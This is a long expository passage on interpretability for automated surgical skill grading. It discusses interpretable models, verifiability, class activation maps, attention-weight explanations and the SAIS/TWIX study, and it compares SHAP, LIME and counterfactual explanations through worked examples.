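If separate explanations are hard to verify, an assessing body could instead choose a model that people can follow directly. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls a model interpretable if its builders have restricted its form, for example to a short list of rules, so that people in the field can use or understand it. A black box is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

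Rudin starts from the premise that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. She has in mind explanations that consist of a second, simpler model built to imitate the original. If this stand-in matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. Suppose a stand-in agrees with a grading model on 95% of 1,000 candidates:

1,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 50

Fifty of the 1,000 candidates would receive reasons for a grade that the grading model did not give them. Rudin concludes that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, or the black box. This goes a little too far for grades, because the assessing body can run both the grading model and the explanation model on every clip and find the 50 disagreements, although the other 950 explanations are harder to deal with.

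Her next premise is that a stand-in can give the same answer as the original for a different reason. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may use only those two and still produce the same pattern. The same could happen in surgery if trainees who grasp the needle more often also take longer. A stand-in that counts grasps might then agree on all 1,000 candidates with a network that measures time, and every explanation it gave would be unfaithful.

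The argument also depends on interpretable models being accurate enough. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data. She suspects that such results are common, because many models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes an interpretable one.

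She therefore suggests a rule: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The premise about accuracy is the least secure one for sensor data. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables whose columns mean something on their own, such as age or number of arrests. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, and a robot's log is closer to a sound recording than to a criminal record. An examiner learns nothing from one velocity reading out of 900. For images, she offers a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs. It is about as accurate as the network it was derived from. The model uses this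 comparison to reach its classification, but the measure of similarity is learned, so a person can see that the model matched two birds' heads without knowing why they scored as similar.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a different objection, which is that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to verify, like any other. Researchers had treated attention weights, which set how much some networks draw on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on this. The builder of a model that counts grasps and bases the grade on the count would likewise have to show that the number is a count of grasps and that nothing else affects the grade.

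Rudin rejects the argument that models should be kept secret to stop candidates from gaming them, because a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a grade depends only on needle repositions, a candidate who knows this can keep a poor first grip and avoid the penalty. Grading the angle and depth of the hold as well would fix this, whereas hiding the rule would leave the grade incomplete. A company that charges for each prediction could also lose its profits if its model were a published list of rules, and Rudin sees no solution to that except through policy. Interpretable models also take more computing and more of the experts' time to build, which she considers worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

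### Four principles from educational testing

*Interpretability from the Ground Up*, a 2025 Stanford University study by Kim, Hardy and colleagues, uses research on educational assessment to identify what different people need from an explanation of an automated score.

Test takers, the candidates in a professional examination, need to be able to trust that a high-stakes score is fair and justified. They or their representatives should have a way to examine how the system reached the score, which also helps to find and correct errors. In practice tests, they need feedback that shows how their work differs from the desired result. Test developers need to know whether the model detects evidence of the construct, which parts of the model they can reuse for another task, and where it has picked up biases or become unstable as the candidates change. Test users, such as educators and policymakers,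 base decisions on the scores, so they need evidence that the model's features and scoring logic cover the rubric.

From these needs Kim and colleagues develop four principles:

- **Faithful:** an explanation should accurately reflect the computation behind the score.
- **Grounded:** the features from which the model starts should be understandable elements that a person can point to in the candidate's work and the task. A grasp of the needle qualifies, while the approximate entropy of an instrument's rotation does not.
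- **Traceable:** the model should consist of separate steps, each with a clear input and a definite job in reasoning from the evidence. One step might count the grasps and another compare the count with the threshold of three.
- **Interchangeable:** a person should be able to take over any step. An examiner who sees two grasps where the model counted four can replace the number, carry out the remaining steps and obtain a new grade.

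If an explanation only had to be faithful, an assessing body could send the candidate the network's weights. The other principles rule this out, and they also make checking easier, because an examiner can test one step at a time. Even so, a model could satisfy all four principles with a bad rubric, such as one that covers only the number of grasps. Kim and colleagues warn that interpretability does not make an assessment valid, and could create false trust if nobody carries out the audits it permits.

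Few existing systems come close to this standard. In a 2023 US government competition to score open-ended mathematics answers, several entries were nearly as accurate as human scorers, but none met the criteria for interpretability. To show that the principles can be applied, Kim and colleagues built a scoring system called AnalyticScore. Its agreement with human scores averaged 0.72 across ten sets of short written answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best opaque model averaged 0.78 and a second human scorer 0.88. This is some evidence against Rudin's hope that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy, though a better interpretable model may exist. Surgical clips may be harder or easier to score than school answers. The principles still need a field study with real candidates and examiners.

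### Verifying the answer instead of the model

Explanations may also help an examiner decide whether to accept a grade. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. They use "help" to mean complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone.

A path drawn through a maze is a clear example of a checkable explanation. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's judgement of a film review doesn't allow such a check, because a review can contain the highlighted praise and still end by calling the film terrible.

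Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24, it did not. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but people performed as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

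An experiment that varied how hard the AI's answers were to check gives firmer support. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 340 people mazes with four possible exits and an AI that was right 80% of the time. In the hardest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. The drawing made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. A further 170 people received the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which took much more work to follow, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation.

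Other experiments seem to show benefits from explanations that only point to parts of the input. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave factory workers at Siemens an AI's quality score for pictures of electronic products. Some workers also saw a heatmap, which colours the areas that mattered most to the score. Average accuracy was 96.3% with the heatmap and 88.6% without it, while the AI alone reached 95.6%. Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's mistakes. This may still fit Fok and Weld's theory, because a worker can compare the coloured area with a picture of a faultless product.

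The same researchers' experiment with 113 radiologists fits this account less well. Heatmaps raised accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. But the radiologists overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without. The gain came from accepting more of its correct predictions. An examiner who uses such explanations to check a grading model might therefore become more accurate overall but worse at catching the model's errors.

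Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the theory itself. Since a program computes the explanation z from the input x and the model's output ŷ, it cannot give an ideal reasoner who already has both any new information:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

where R is the best performance that anyone could expect to achieve with that information. Explanations can therefore help only because real people make imperfect use of what is in front of them, and there are ways to improve this without verifying an answer. A warning that the model is unreliable may lead an examiner to rely more on her own knowledge, for instance. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and random words verify nothing.

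Fok and Weld can explain much of that result. Explanations of any quality tend to increase trust, and trusting an AI that is better than its users makes them more accurate. Fok and Weld count the hotel experiment as a failure because the people did not outperform the AI. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as help. Fok and Weld's stricter standard is more useful for an examiner who is supposed to be a safeguard.

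*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that explanations had, on average, no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI. Explanations may help more when people also get feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that in the few studies that told people whether their decisions had been right, people and AI tended to do better together than either did alone, especially when the people also saw explanations. Examiners seldom get such feedback, because no later event reveals the correct grade for a clip.

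Some parts of a rubric have no answer that an examiner could verify. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between problems with a demonstrably correct answer and matters of judgement. The number of grasps has a correct answer, but "flow of operation" is largely a matter of judgement, and no explanation will let an examiner prove that a score of 2 out of 5 is right. Even a clear factual error in the explanation does not determine the correct grade. If the explanation mentions four grasps and the clip shows two, the candidate may still have handled the needle badly, so the examiner has to grade the clip from scratch.

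Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. An examiner who can confirm "low skill" from the clip and the rubric does not need to know how the model reached that grade. That is reasonable for one clip, but CK was entitled to learn the procedure the credit agency had actually applied to her, and a correct answer reached by a different procedure would not have told her that. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations can be useful in debugging and audits. If a model marks down everyone filmed at one hospital, an examiner can correct the grades one at a time, but somebody has to examine the model to find out why it marks them down.

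## Explanations that point to moments in the recording

An importance map scores every moment of a recording by how much it supposedly mattered to the grade. Researchers often draw it as colours along the path of an instrument. If the map for the candidate's clip were bright at each of her four grasps, an examiner could go straight to those seconds. Whether the map would also confirm that the grasps lowered her grade depends on how researchers compute it. Surgical researchers have mainly used either the last layer of filters in a network that averages over time or attention weights.

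### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map for photographs. It suits any network that ends with an average and a weighted sum, such as the one that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues built for the robot's motion data. Let A_k(t) be the output of filter k at moment t, T the number of moments, and b_c the bias, a constant that the network adds to the score for grade c. The score is

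z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_k,c · (1/T) Σ_t A_k(t)

Both steps are sums, so their order can change without changing the result:

z_c = b_c + (1/T) Σ_t M_c(t), where M_c(t) = Σ_k w_k,c · A_k(t)

M_c(t) is the class activation map. Its average plus the bias equals the score exactly. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, because it has little or no effect on accuracy.)

In a recording with four moments, two filters might output 0, 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1. If the weights for "novice" are 2 and −1, the map is −1, 7, −1, −1. Its average is 1, and adding a bias of 0.5 gives a score of 1.5 for "novice". Only the second moment favours "novice".

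The score is not yet the grade, however, because the network compares the scores for all the grades. For any two grades a and b,

ln(p_a / p_b) = (b_a − b_b) + (1/T) Σ_t [M_a(t) − M_b(t)]

If the second moment also has a value of 7 on the map for "expert", it does not favour "novice" over "expert", however bright it looks. To understand why she got one grade rather than another, a candidate needs the difference between the maps for those two grades.

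The map is also inexact about the raw recording. A filter in the first layer covers three readings, and each of the next two layers adds one reading on either side, so every value on the map depends on seven readings, or about 0.23 seconds. Each reading contains 76 measurements, so each value depends on 532 numbers, and the equation does not divide the value among them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to treat such a map as a description of the original input, although it adds that networks of this kind do keep information close to where it came from. The imprecise timing matters little for this network, since an examiner hardly needs to know the moment of a grasp more precisely than a quarter of a second. The larger problem is that the map does not show which measurements produced a value. A peak during a grasp could come from the gripper closing, the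 angle of the instrument or the speed of the other hand.

Averaging also turns a count into a rate, so a network that responded only to grasps would give the same score for four grasps in 60 seconds as for two in 30. But the candidate's rubric limits the number of grasps. A map with a bright spot at every grasp would look right to an examiner and would not show that the score depends on the rate.

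The derivation no longer holds for the many networks that have further layers after the filters. Grad-CAM, a popular extension, still gives each filter a single weight, the score's average sensitivity to that filter over the whole input. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of each picture because they had fixed the relevant weights at zero. Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of that strip. This can happen because the later layers may use a filter's output in one place and ignore it in another, while Grad-CAM applies the same weight everywhere. The plain class activation map avoids this problem because the network itself applies the same weight to a filter's output at every moment.

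Surgical studies also use Grad-CAM. In *Artificial intelligence-based action recognition and skill assessment in robotic cardiac surgery simulation*, the maps centred on the needle, suture and instrument tips during suturing, and on the tissue during dissection. The study reports 93% accuracy for a network that recognised the action and 56% for one that told novices from experts. One would expect maps like these from a network that can tell suturing from dissection, so they are poor evidence that a network has learned anything about skill.

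A builder can also make the map part of the model's calculation. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) replaces the last layers of a standard image network with a layer that produces one map per class, and the network averages each map to get that class's score. This did not reduce accuracy on photographs of the retina, where one network went from 90.7% to 91.5% and another stayed at 89.9%. Soft-CAM removes the approximation in Grad-CAM, but each value on the map still summarises a whole patch of the input.

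### Maps of surgical skill

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues brought class activation maps to skill grading in 2018. An earlier method had scored short stretches of movement by how typical they were of each skill level, but it classified only 61.1% of knot-tying trials correctly, far fewer than the new network did. The 2018 paper illustrates the map with one trial by a novice, subject H. The map colours the path of the left-hand control, with red marking the movements that contributed most to the "novice" classification.

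The follow-up, *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data*, sets a novice's path beside an expert's and identifies the novice's red and orange stretches as one gesture, pulling the suture. It also maps the predicted examiner's scores for a knot-tying trial by another surgeon, subject E. The map for suture and needle handling has few red stretches, while the map for quality of the final product has several. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues find this reasonable, because judging the product means considering the whole trial. But the robot's log contains only the movements of the handles and instruments, so the network has to infer the knot's quality from them. Its red stretches can mark only those movements, not the flaws an examiner would see in the knot itself.

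Neither paper tests the maps. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues acknowledge that expert surgeons should check whether the network found the main reason for a classification. They report no experiment that removes the red stretches to see whether the grade changes. They trained each network 40 times from random starting weights and averaged the accuracies, but do not report whether the 40 networks produced similar maps.

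These networks were tested only on surgeons they had been trained on, so they may also have used the surgeon's identity as a shortcut. If a network had learned to recognise surgeon H from a habit in pulling the suture, the map would be red in the same place. It would correctly show when the evidence arose, but it would mislead a trainee who took it as advice on technique.

*Video-based formative and summative assessment of surgical tasks using deep learning* includes a test of its maps. The researchers tracked the scissors and grasper in videos of pattern cutting and computed a map for each trial. In one failed attempt, which took 256 seconds, the map was high while the student repeatedly tried to cut the first half of the circle. For the test, the researchers multiplied each recording by its map and trained a new network on the results. The new network classified trials significantly better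 than the original network.

That result concerns the second network, but a faithful explanation has to describe the first. Accuracy might also rise for a simpler reason. The average of a map, plus the bias, is the first network's score, so multiplying a recording by its map can give the second network information about that score. This could make the second network more accurate even if the bright moments had no particular meaning for an examiner.

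### Attention weights

Newer grading models often use attention, a mechanism that gives each moment a weight and combines the moments accordingly. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review of the field, describes the resulting maps as interpretable. In the simplest version, the network computes a relevance score for each moment, uses the softmax to turn the scores into weights α_t that add up to one, and averages the moments' internal representations h_t with those weights:

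h = Σ_t α_t · h_t

If the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, each moment has a value v_t, the output that it would produce alone, and the overall output is z = Σ_t α_t · v_t. Suppose someone cuts out moment t and rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to one. The output then changes by

α_t · (z − v_t) / (1 − α_t)

How much the output changes when a moment is cut out depends on the moment's value as well as its weight. Suppose three moments have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 5, so the output is 2. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 after each cut, cutting out the first moment leaves the output at 2, while cutting out the third lowers it to 1.67. An examiner who used only a map of the weights would check the first moment, even though removing the third changes the output more.

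In real networks, h_t usually also contains information from other moments, so a high weight at second 12 may reflect something that happened at second 3.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from one word to the next. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the output's sensitivity to each word averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words, it was about 0.65.

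Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative weights. In one negative review, the network had put most weight on the word "waste". They moved the weight to "was", changed nothing else in the network, and got practically the same output. In their view, the two words could not both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either one would be misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from any working model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and adjusted the weights separately for each text. The average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights would be expected to produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

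Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed some fairer tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news datasets this made almost no difference to accuracy, so attention could hardly explain anything there. Another trains an entire second network to match the original's outputs while using weights that are as different as possible. This can be done, although the resulting weights differ less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that looked at words one at a time. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter.

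The two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the rivals should concern anyone who wants one faithful account of a decision, and they consider attention more defensible as a source of plausible explanations. Later results complicate both positions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training rivals did not work for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where the weights did correlate with importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention failed as an explanation.

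None of these experiments involved surgical video. But a model that sorts long clips into "low skill" and "high skill" resembles the film-review model in that both use many weights to produce one number. Alternative weights were easy to find in the film-review case, so an assessing body should treat a high weight as a suggestion about where to look, and test its effect on the grade separately.

### SAIS and the seconds that raters marked

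The most thorough study of importance maps in surgical grading concerns SAIS, an AI system built to recognise what surgeons do and how well they do it. Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*. SAIS extracts features from each video frame and from the motion between frames. An attention mechanism combines these features into a summary of the clip, which the network uses to grade it. When Kiyasseh and colleagues removed the attention mechanism, the share of correct predictions about which part of a stitch a clip showed fell by about 20 percentage points. The mechanism therefore matters, at least for that task, but this does not show that the most heavily weighted frames matter most. Kiyasseh and colleagues assessed the explanations only qualitatively.

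*A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* measured them on 20- to 30-second clips of prostate removals, taken from the step in which the surgeon stitches the bladder to the urethra. The researchers trained SAIS only on clips from the University of Southern California (USC), drawn from 78 videos by 19 surgeons. They then applied it to clips of 18 surgeons at St. Antonius Hospital in Gronau, Germany, and five at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas.

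Two trained raters, who stood in for examiners, marked the seconds that justified a low-skill grade. Needle handling received this grade for three or more grasps, as in the candidate's case. Needle driving received it for four or more adjustments while pushing the needle through tissue, or for pulling the needle all the way back out. The raters practised until their marks overlapped by more than 80%, and where they still disagreed, the researchers kept only the seconds both had marked. The raters did not mark high-skill clips because those contain no violations.

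The researchers compared the attention weights with the raters' marks by counting every frame whose weight was above some threshold as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters had also marked, and recall is the share of marked frames that the system highlighted. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the two across thresholds, with 1 for perfect agreement. At USC the area was 0.488 for needle handling and 0.428 for needle driving.

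Even a random map would have an area of about 30%, roughly the share of frames that the raters marked. SAIS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between chance and perfect agreement for needle handling, and less than a fifth for needle driving. A trainee who followed the highlights would do better than one who picked moments at random, but would often watch the wrong seconds.

### Better maps for some surgeons than for others

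For needle handling, agreement was higher at the two hospitals that had supplied no training data (0.629 at St. Antonius and 0.551 at Houston Methodist) than at USC. The researchers suspect USC's clips were harder because it had more novices, whose technique varies more.

Agreement also varied within a hospital. The researchers compared operations on smaller prostates (up to 49 millilitres) with operations on larger ones, which can take longer. At USC the area was about 0.54 for the smaller and 0.47 for the larger. At St. Antonius it was 0.63 for both, and at Houston Methodist it was higher for the larger (0.63) than for the smaller (0.58). Comparisons by surgeon experience and by cancer severity were similarly inconsistent. When 38 medical students without robotic experience stitched a gel model, the maps matched the raters' marks less well for men than for women.

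The reversal means an assessing body could not measure the gap at one hospital and apply a correction at the next. It would have to check the maps at each hospital where it used them. Some of the differences may not come from the quality of the maps, though. A random map scores higher when raters mark a larger share of the clip, so a group with longer marked stretches would appear to get better explanations. And with five surgeons at Houston Methodist, one surgeon's habits could produce much of the result there.

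The researchers call these differences an explanation bias and say it is not yet known whether they cause notable harm. The concern is reasonable for coaching, because trainees who regularly get worse pointers may learn more slowly. Bias in the grades is a separate problem, since a model could grade two groups equally well and still highlight less useful moments for one.

### Training the model to reproduce the marks

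To improve the maps, the researchers developed TWIX, short for "training with explanations". TWIX adds a small module to SAIS that takes the internal representation of each frame and outputs a number ŷ_t between 0 and 1, its estimate of whether a rater would mark that frame. With y_t = 1 for marked frames and 0 for the rest, the standard cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ_t [ y_t · log ŷ_t + (1 − y_t) · log(1 − ŷ_t) ]

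If a rater marked a frame, it adds 0.11 to the loss when the module outputs 0.9 and 2.30 when the module outputs 0.1. The published formula has y_t and 1 − y_t swapped, which would teach the module to pick out the unmarked frames. Given the results, this must be a misprint. Training minimises the sum of this loss and SAIS's usual loss for the grade, so the marks influence the layers that both tasks share.

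The table shows agreement with the raters' marks for needle handling and the accuracy of the grades for both skills. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a high-skill clip above a low-skill one.

| Measure | USC | St. Antonius | Houston Methodist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling: agreement of attention weights without TWIX | 0.488 | 0.629 | 0.551 |
| Handling: agreement of attention weights with TWIX | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.617 |
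| Handling: agreement of the TWIX module's output | 0.677 | 0.724 | 0.697 |
| Handling: grade accuracy without and with TWIX | 0.849, 0.859 | 0.873, 0.885 | 0.795, 0.794 |
| Driving: grade accuracy without and with TWIX | 0.822, 0.850 | 0.800, 0.837 | 0.728, 0.757 |

Agreement on needle handling rose at every hospital, although all the marks used in training came from USC. Agreement on needle driving barely improved. The researchers attribute this to needle driving varying more, so that the important frames in one clip don't help much in identifying those in another.

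They also report that TWIX reduces the explanation bias, which they measure by agreement for the worst-served group. For needle handling, in the comparison by prostate size, this agreement rose from about 0.50 to 0.60 at USC and by more at the other two hospitals. The starting values do not quite match the group figures reported earlier in the same study. Higher agreement benefits the worst-served group, but the gap narrows only if the other group gains less.

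TWIX depends on people marking clips second by second, which the researchers describe as difficult and time-consuming for experts. The marking was feasible here because EASE defines exactly what counts as a fault. Two raters would probably find it much harder to agree on which seconds show poor "flow of operation".

### Agreement is evidence of plausibility

The raters knew that each clip had a low grade and marked the places where it broke the rubric, but they did not know how SAIS had graded it. Agreement with their marks therefore measures whether an explanation is plausible. The study calls this "reliability", which can easily suggest more. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed an explanation is reliable only if it matches a human one, and they worry that this would overlook useful discoveries, such as a fault that no rubric mentions. For a candidate who wants to contest a grade,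 the more serious problem is that the explanation may not describe how the model reached it.

SAIS computes the grade from its summary of the clip, without using the TWIX module's output. An engineer could delete the module after training and every grade would stay the same. Even if the candidate's grade came from the speed of her left-hand instrument, the module could mark all four grasps perfectly, as long as the frames' representations also contained enough information to detect a grasp. Its agreement with the raters would then be 1, even though its explanation of the grade was false.

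Low agreement between the map and the raters is just as ambiguous. If a map highlights an empty background, it may misrepresent what the model uses, or the model may really be using the background to recognise the hospital. Training the map to match the raters would make it look better in both cases, but in the second it would hide the model's reliance on the background, which an auditor needs to know about.

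The best defence of TWIX is that it changes the grading model as well as the explanation. The grade and the module share most of the network, so learning to find grasps should make information about grasps more available for grading. The attention weights, which do affect the grade, moved closer to the raters' marks even though the TWIX loss does not train them directly. The grades also became more accurate in five of the six comparisons, including at hospitals whose data was not used to train SAIS. These results are consistent with the researchers' hope that TWIX would stop the model from relying on shortcuts.

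This is a good argument for training with TWIX, but it does not show that the highlighted seconds produced the grade. Attention can shift to different moments without those moments having more influence on the output. Extra labels also often help a network learn better features in general, which could raise accuracy by itself. The results for needle driving do not fit the reply well either. Grade accuracy improved most there, by about 0.03 at each hospital, but agreement with the marks hardly changed, so the improvement apparently did not come from the model learning to highlight the same moments as the raters.

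A direct test would remove the marked seconds from each clip, remove an equal number of unmarked seconds from a copy, and compare how much the grade changed in each case. If TWIX training tied the grade to the grasps, the gap between the two changes should be larger after training than before. The study reports no such experiment, which matters less when the explanations are used for coaching than when they are used to explain a failed examination.

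Builders can also apply the human guidance to a part of the network that the grade depends on. In *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024) used the positions of instrument tips to train the attention inside a model that classifies surgeons as experts or novices. According to Amjad, in *Temporal Explainable AI Models for Surgery Evaluation*, this helped the model tell experts from novices on unfamiliar data. An engineer could delete the TWIX module without affecting the grades, but not this attention. Still, high attention at an instrument's tip could have more than one explanation, such as that the grade depended on how the surgeon moved the instrument or on which model of instrument the hospital had bought.

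## Explanations that divide the grade among measurements

An importance map shows which moments in the recording affected the score, but not which measurements did. A feature attribution divides the model's output among its input measurements, so a candidate might learn that her time contributed 0.3 to a "fail" and her path length 0.2. The method suits models that work from a short list of summary measurements, because each share then belongs to a named measurement. The two best-known versions are SHAP and LIME.

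### Shapley values and SHAP

The mathematics comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. In a grading model, the measurements are the players and the output is the winnings. Let M be the number of measurements and S any subset of them. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the measurements in S keep the candidate's values and the others take values from other people's recordings. The Shapley value of measurement i is

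φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in the output when measurement i joins the subset. The fraction in front is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the measurements in S come before i, so φ_i is the average change over all orders.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and showed that only this division has three desirable properties. First, the shares plus a base value, the average output over the other recordings, add up to the model's output. Second, a missing measurement gets a share of zero. Third, if a builder changes the model so that a measurement contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other measurements are, its share does not fall.

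With 25 measurements there are more than 33 million subsets, so SHAP software estimates the values. One procedure starts with another person's recording, chosen at random, and replaces its measurements with the candidate's one at a time, in random order. It calculates the change in the model's output at each step, repeats this many times and averages the changes for each measurement. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, gets similar accuracy from fewer runs of the model by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of subsets.

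A linear model needs no sampling if its measurements are independent. The share is then the measurement's weight times its distance from the average:

φ_i = w_i · (x_i − mean of x_i)

If each extra second adds 0.01 to the score for "fail" and the candidate took 30 seconds longer than average, her time gets a share of 0.3.

### Too slow or too long

Suppose a model outputs 1 (fail) for anyone who takes more than 120 seconds over an exercise or moves the instrument more than 3 metres, and 0 (pass) for everyone else. A candidate takes 150 seconds and moves the instrument 4 metres. The software starts with the measurements of a reference candidate who is within both limits and replaces them with hers one at a time. If it replaces the time first, the output goes from 0 to 1, so time gets a credit of 1 and path length gets 0. If it replaces the path length first, the credits are reversed. Averaged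 over the two orders, each measurement gets 0.5.

The arithmetic is right, but the candidate would still fail if she corrected only her time or only her path length. She could easily conclude that a faster time would get her halfway to a pass. A second model, which fails only people who exceed both limits, would pass her if she corrected either fault, yet it produces the same Shapley values. Neither measurement alone changes its output, so whichever is added second gets the full 1, and each again averages 0.5.

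The shares also depend on the baseline, the recordings that supply the replacement values. Suppose the baseline for the first model contains equal numbers of people who are within both limits, over only one, over only the other, and over both. The model fails three quarters of them, so the base value is 0.75 and each of the candidate's measurements gets only 0.125. If the baseline is instead one slow person with a short path, the model fails that person too, and both measurements get 0. All of these are exact Shapley values for the same grade from the same model. An assessing body will give a candidate different reasons if it compares her with a competent surgeon than if it compares her with last year's trainees, and nobody can reproduce either set of reasons without knowing the baseline.

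### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the grading model's behaviour around one case. The software makes many altered versions of the candidate's measurements and runs them through the grading model. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the grading model, and L is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, weighted by π so that versions closer to the original count more. Ω is a penalty for complexity. The simple model g is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

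In the first slow-or-long model, each measurement can take either the candidate's value or the reference candidate's, which gives four combinations. With equal weights and no penalty, LIME's best fit has a coefficient of 0.5 for each measurement and a constant of 0.25. These add up to 1.25, but the grading model's output for the candidate is 1. If the weight halves with each measurement switched to the reference value, the coefficients fall to 0.33. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are heuristic, so its coefficients need not add up to the output as Shapley values do. Kernel SHAP is in effect the same regression with different weights.

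The altered versions could instead stay very close to 150 seconds and 4 metres. The grading model would fail all of them, and both coefficients would be zero. These zeros describe the model correctly near the candidate's performance but don't help someone who wants to pass. LIME's results can also vary with the alterations the software happens to make. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a 2025 review of explainable AI in surgery, advises caution for this reason.

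Two methods can therefore disagree even when both are implemented correctly. This gives an assessing body some room to choose the explanation it prefers, unless it commits to a method, a baseline and settings before grading anyone.

### Changes that would alter the grade

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different grade. For the first model, the explanation would be that the candidate would have passed if she had taken at most 120 seconds and moved the instrument at most 3 metres. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that this kind of information might be enough in CK's credit case.

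Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use two related definitions from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of measurements whose values guarantee the grade, whatever values the other measurements take. A contrastive explanation is a set of measurements that can change the grade while the others stay fixed. Neither set may include unnecessary measurements. These definitions distinguish the two models that the Shapley values could not tell apart.

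| | Model that fails people over either limit | Model that fails only people over both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with someone within both limits | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Abductive: what guarantees the fail | Her time alone, or her path length alone | Her time and path length together |
| Contrastive: what has to change for a pass | Both | Either one |

Counterfactuals are limited because several can be true at once, as the last cell shows. A model with dozens of measurements may have a great many, and someone has to choose which to send. If a different hospital in the background would also have turned the fail into a pass, a letter that mentions only path length is accurate but hides the shortcut.

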